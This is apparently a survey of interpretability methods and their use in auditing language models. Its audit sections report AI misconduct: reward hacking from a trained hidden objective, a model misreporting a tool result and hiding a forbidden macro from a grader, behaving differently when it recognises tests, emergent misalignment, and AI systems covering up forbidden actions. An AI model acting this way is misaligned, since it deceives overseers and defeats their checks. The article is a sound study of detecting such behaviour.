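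An attribution graph takes far more computation because every feature in it is a target with its own backward pass. *circuit-tracer* therefore includes at most 7,500 features by default and processes them in batches of 256. If 100 features are active per token, this limit covers every active feature on a prompt of 75 tokens, but only a quarter of them on a prompt of 300 tokens. Graphs of long documents or long chains of reasoning are much less complete unless the user raises the limit, which takes more computation.

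Building a graph takes less memory than the size of a CLT suggests, because it requires decoder vectors only for active features. In the Gemma-2-2B example, the decoder vectors for a thousand active features take up about 62 MB out of 26.5 GB. *circuit-tracer* can load these vectors as needed and move other data to ordinary memory or disk. Its Gemma-2-2B tutorial runs on the free processors in Google Colab, which have 15 GB of memory.

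**Steering** needs the least. Clamping one ReLU feature at width 3,584 takes 7,169 numbers (14 KB). Clamping a TopK feature requires running the whole encoder (0.94 GB in this example) at every token. Adding a fixed multiple of the decoder vector instead of clamping requires no encoder for either kind of dictionary.

Running a very large model takes more computing resources than any of these tools. The open model DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB even at 8 bits each. Goodfire's dictionary release for it, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, included databases of the examples that activate each feature most strongly, because most independent researchers would find the model difficult to run.

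### Released dictionaries

Few researchers could afford to train a full set of dictionaries, so the open models that researchers study are largely those with published dictionaries. A dictionary's training text also matters, because the dictionary mostly learns concepts that are common in that text.

| Collection | Models | Parts of the model | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLPs, transcoders | Google's pretraining text, then chats |
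| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLPs, transcoders | SlimPajama |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | Alibaba's pretraining text |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLPs | FineWeb-Edu |
| Goodfire, Llama | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 of the 70B model | LMSYS chats |
| Goodfire, R1 | DeepSeek R1, 671B | Layer 37 | Reasoning and mathematics |

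Gemma Scope 2 is the broadest of these. It has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features for every layer, and residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features at four depths in each model. It has CLTs only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Even for these, McDougall and colleagues saved time by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries. They skipped later features that repeated one they had already chosen.

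For the larger Gemma models, the collection includes crosscoders, which are SAEs whose features help reconstruct several layers at once (four here). Many of its transcoders also have a skip connection, a matrix that predicts the linear part of an MLP's output directly from its input. The features then represent the rest. Adding the skip connection improved both the reconstruction and the graphs.

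*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the Qwen3-Instruct dictionaries as a complement to *Qwen-Scope*. All but one of the *Qwen-Scope* models are base models, which have not been trained to chat, and its dictionaries were trained on private text. The newer dictionaries cover chat models and were trained on public text, so other researchers can reproduce them.

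Goodfire released its Llama dictionaries in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The 70B dictionary has an average of 121 active features per token. Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one because they were harmful or dead. Many of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime in the chats used for training, so the dictionaries may lack the features needed to study how these models represent such content. Goodfire also found that narrower and sparser dictionaries than usual were better for steering, though probably worse for classifying text.

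Individual researchers are often the first to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for newer models. As of October 2026, Neuronpedia lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 32B version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. They replace the MLP in each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An SAE on the residual stream works as before, and *Qwen-Scope* covers two models of this kind. For both, the Qwen Team also trained wider dictionaries to capture finer detail. These have 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, instead of 16 times.

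An SAE on a layer's output can also show which expert activates a feature. The output y is a sum of the active experts' outputs u_j, each multiplied by a weight g_j from the router. Before ReLU or TopK, the value of feature i is therefore

w_i · y + b_i = Σ_j g_j (w_i · u_j) + b_i

Each term in the sum is the exact contribution of one expert. Zhuo and colleagues applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, while the largest router weight averaged 23%. Over half of the features in each layer had exactly one expert that regularly supplied at least a fifth of their input. One expert mainly activates features for Java and Android, and another activates features for web pages.

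This kind of attribution takes almost no extra computation, but it covers only the step from experts to features within one layer. It does not show why the router chose those experts.

### Software and the largest models so far

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced *circuit-tracer* with examples for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The library now supports per-layer transcoders for models up to Gemma 3 27B and a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma 3 needs an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory. *CLT-Forge* trains a CLT and labels its features, then passes the result to *circuit-tracer* to compute graphs. Its largest demonstration is the CLT for Llama-3.2-1B.

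A library may support a model on which no one has published results, so the table gives the largest models on which the researchers named here and in earlier sections have demonstrated each tool. Anthropic has not disclosed the sizes of its models.

| Tool | Anthropic model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboards | Claude 3 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1, 671B (Goodfire) |
| Attribution to one output | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B (Guo and colleagues) |
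| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen-3 14B (Hanna and Ameisen) |
| Steering | Claude 3 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1, 671B (Goodfire) |

The R1 dashboards are downloadable lists of examples. Neuronpedia added interactive dashboards and labels for Llama 3.3 70B, which it described at the time as its biggest model yet. Hanna and Ameisen describe their study of planning as the largest study of feature circuits in open models. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Claude 3.5 Haiku with up to 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens.

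Attribution to one output could probably work on much larger open models, since it needs only one backward pass and a dictionary for one layer. Attribution graphs are harder to extend to models of that size because they need dictionaries for every layer.

The work on R1 also suggests that methods developed on smaller models may need changes. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering from the first token of this reasoning, as the researchers usually did with other models, failed. Steering worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay," so the researchers suspect that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt.

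They also found that when they made some features too strong, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent. This happened, for example, with a feature that made it answer more quickly. The researchers suggest that the model may detect a disturbance to its activity and correct itself, but they had not investigated this systematically. Anyone who tested only a high strength could wrongly conclude that such a feature has no effect.

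## Use in model audits, and tools that need no dictionary

In a model audit, researchers look for goals or habits that the developer did not intend and try to find their cause. Researchers have used dictionary features in several audits since 2025. They usually had simpler methods as well, so it is hard to measure how much the features contributed.

### The hidden-objective exercise

In March 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model (Marks, Treutlein and others, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The trainers first taught the model from documents about flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general goal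 of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included dictionary features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

The features helped auditors find an objective they did not know in advance. But the successful teams could also read the training data, and Samuel Marks later listed semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, as a good baseline in the exercise. Someone with the data but no dictionary could probably have found the objective too.

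### Persona features and emergent misalignment

When developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, it sometimes becomes malicious on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI steered with the dictionary features whose activations had changed most during such fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment represented what they call a toxic persona. The team could also use its activation to predict whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned. OpenAI's attribution study later improved on this method of choosing features by their change in activation.

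Other researchers had already found the misbehaviour from the models' answers. Studying the features added a possible warning sign and an explanation, which is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned from its training text. Part of that explanation was available without a dictionary, because some misaligned reasoning models wrote about having a "bad boy persona" before they answered.

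### Audits of Claude models

The best-known case from a Claude audit concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

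Studying the model's internal activity therefore corrected a wrong result from the behavioural tests, but a dictionary was not essential. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Google DeepMind also point out that it is hard to verify whether a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness or from a side effect of the steering.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors used features to confirm and refine a finding from another method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

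Automated behavioural tests had turned up this habit, and a method that translates the model's internal activity into text suggested that it arose because the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The auditors then drew an attribution graph, which showed features for "ends with 91" active across the original problem. The graph also showed something the model's answer could not reveal, which was that the model attended to both this earlier result and the tool's output when writing its final answer, but more strongly to the earlier result.

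### Detecting harmful intent

These cases do not show how often a dictionary works better than a simpler tool. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a direct comparison of the two for detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They chose a task that people outside interpretability care about and where they thought dictionaries might have an advantage.

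The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which computes a score from the model's activity x:

v · x + c

Training on labelled examples sets the vector v and the number c. A sparse SAE probe computes its score from only k features instead:

Σ v_i f_i + c

The sum is over the k chosen features. The researchers expected that a sparse probe, which uses only a few meaningful features, would not pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, as a probe that can use every direction might. If so, the sparse probe should do better on unfamiliar prompts.

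They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts. They added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's safeguards, to some harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that did not occur in training.

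| Probe | Training examples | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on x | Fits | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Does not fit | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Fits | Distinctly worse |

The first dictionaries had not been trained on conversations written by the model, so the researchers fine-tuned them on chats. This closed only about half of the gap. An ordinary linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction x̂ did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on x. Some of the information about harmful intent must therefore be in the reconstruction error, so no choice of features can recover it.

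*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same researchers say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

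Marks disputed what such experiments prove about dictionaries. Even a perfect dictionary, with every feature meaningful and nothing missing, might not give probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. Another commenter argued that the labels reflect what people consider harmful intent, while a dictionary may have found the model's own slightly different concept. Predicting whether the model will refuse would test the model's concept.

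Both objections have some merit, but a developer who needs a working detector and has labelled examples of harmful requests should still train a linear probe, which takes less compute and works better.

### Concepts that nobody has named

A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. Defenders of dictionaries respond to the negative results by arguing that features are most useful earlier, when a researcher has a puzzling behaviour and no hypothesis. Their critics largely agree. Google DeepMind describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, and its examples include the hidden objective and features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place.

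Using their SAE probes, Smith and colleagues found that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the linear probes, since those could otherwise have relied on them too. The researchers think they could have found the differences without a dictionary given more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods did about as well at this kind of task.

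Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, and most of the rest to controlling a concept when no data isolates it. Marks and colleagues did this when they removed gender from their biography classifier. That example has since become less impressive, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed but still expects harder cases to arise. A participant in the same discussion doubted this, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into creating the missing data instead.

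After the probing results and disappointing results elsewhere, including those from AxBench, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority but did not stop it. Members of the team released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, describes the team's new approach. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a practical problem, chooses a task on which it can measure success today, and tries simple methods such as prompting, probes and reading the model's reasoning before designing new ones.

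In its SAE work, the team most regrets spending months improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how useful a given improvement was. Researchers can't say how small the reconstruction error must be before a dictionary is reliable enough for auditing, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that the error is going away.

### Translating activity into text

Sparse dictionaries are most useful for discovery, but other tools can now be used for it too. These methods differ in what they produce and in what has to be trained first.

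| Tool | Describes activity as | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary | A weighted set of features, which still need labels | The dictionary |
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs | Two language models |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | None, but an average over many texts |
| Single neurons | The model's own MLP units, which still need labels | None |

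SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, because a trained researcher has to interpret their output. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text directly. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activity vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the average of

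‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's result. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training favours those from which the reconstructor does best.

This objective does not require readable text, and without preparation the two copies of the model produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, after which they explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activity. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction, so the two models do not seem to communicate through a hidden code.

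The descriptions are often wrong in their details. On a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about general themes were more accurate than statements about names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. Researchers checked these patterns on claims about the input text, which can be compared with the text itself. Nobody has established that the patterns also hold for claims about what a model intends.

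The method is useful for suggesting hypotheses that people can test in other ways. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began and, in one prompt, even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue. The auditors then suspected, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to and added a variable that falsely indicated it had used none. The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model had not mentioned in its output.

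Researchers can also edit a description and steer with the difference between the two reconstructions:

Δ = AR(edited z) − AR(original z)

In one test, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of a single token and steered with Δ, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. Since the edit does not mention odd numbers, this is evidence that the description captured something the model used. Steering of this kind is not reliable, though. Attempts to change the planned rhyme of a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

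For evaluation awareness, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each conversation and counted the model as aware if any description indicated it. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag about 40% of conversations in which the model was not aware. In practice, it flagged only 2 of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were about designing evaluations. Measured awareness was higher on tests than in ordinary use and fell when the researchers made tests more realistic, even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

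The test most comparable to earlier audits uses the model with the hidden objective. Automated auditors equipped with an NLA found the root cause of its misbehaviour more effectively than baselines, and they could succeed without the training data. However, an NLA takes more computation than an SAE. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study, about two-thirds of the model in these experiments, so the verbalizer and reconstructor together have roughly 1.7 times as many layers as the original model. The verbalizer also writes several paragraphs for each description, whereas an SAE encodes a token with one matrix multiplication.

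Researchers can check NLAs against dictionaries, and vice versa. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and active SAE features, although the descriptions were often more specific than any feature. They propose using NLAs to generate ideas with little human time, and attribution graphs or other slower methods to test those ideas.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic introduced in 2026, translates a model's internal activity into a list of tokens. This list accounts for a direction's indirect effects through later layers, which the token lists on dashboards leave out.

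A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of a later vector changes with each entry of an earlier one. The lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one fixed matrix J per layer. Multiplying the activity x by J estimates its typical effect on the later vector, and this estimate can be compared with the directions that promote each token. J can also be applied to a neuron's output vector or a feature's decoder vector.

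If all positions are weighted equally, a few bad ones can distort the average. For example, if one of the rates is 1 at 99 positions and 101 at another, the average is 2, twice the actual rate at 99 of the 100 positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce this problem by sorting the activity at each layer into clusters, computing a matrix for each cluster and learning how much weight to give it. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings.

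Their version, the J++ lens, also replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation and filters out spurious tokens. Across their evaluations as a whole, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They ask readers to treat the finding like preliminary work presented at a lab meeting. The finding does not show how the lens compares with a dictionary. A list of single tokens also can't easily express an idea such as "the user is pretending to be a doctor".

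### Returning to single neurons

Researchers first turned to dictionaries because single neurons seem to mix meanings. In late 2026, two groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

In most recent models, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be positive or negative:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by *a*, to the residual stream. The neuron is therefore like a dictionary feature with a more complicated encoder, except that it is part of the model and leaves no reconstruction error.

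Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the earlier components that caused them and the later ones that used them, treating each group as one role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

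AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the test was easy because the inactive passages were random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

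A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still contribute only one concept at a time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the output "John" in texts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

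The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports practical tests from the Anthropic Fellows Program. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same weakness in SAE probes.

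Steering went better, as the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without training or labels. For auditing, the researchers compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A dictionary trained on the original model might miss changes like these, but neurons can be matched one to one between the two models.

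### The dispute over superposition

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with several meanings. The classic evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover that circuit, now says no later neuron uses the combination. In a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

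The essay's alternative is that a neuron develops new meanings from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call this combination arbitrary. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. According to the essay, these numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

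Interpretable neurons would not remove the need for short descriptions. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
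|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B uses 360 features per token, hundreds of times fewer than the number of neurons needed in models of about this size. Dictionaries give a much shorter description, but they introduce reconstruction error. A single narrow task may need far fewer neurons than ordinary text does, as Arora and colleagues showed with their neuron circuits.

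Even if every MLP neuron were easy to interpret, the neurons' output vectors would still have to overlap in the residual stream, because a language model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions. The Goodfire results are therefore evidence against the idea that MLP neurons are too mixed to interpret, but much weaker evidence against using a dictionary to describe the stream.

For audits, it matters whether interpretability results hold on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, because interpretability is partly meant to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

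### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic did more than any other company to develop dictionaries for large models. Its long-term aim was to break a network into interpretable parts and explain how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text has been easier.

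Tools that inspect internal activity are becoming more urgent because developers can learn less from a model's written reasoning as more of its thinking happens without words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team increasingly has to explain such incidents to the public. An investigator may need to know what a model had concluded when it acted, and can use an approximate answer if other evidence supports it. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.
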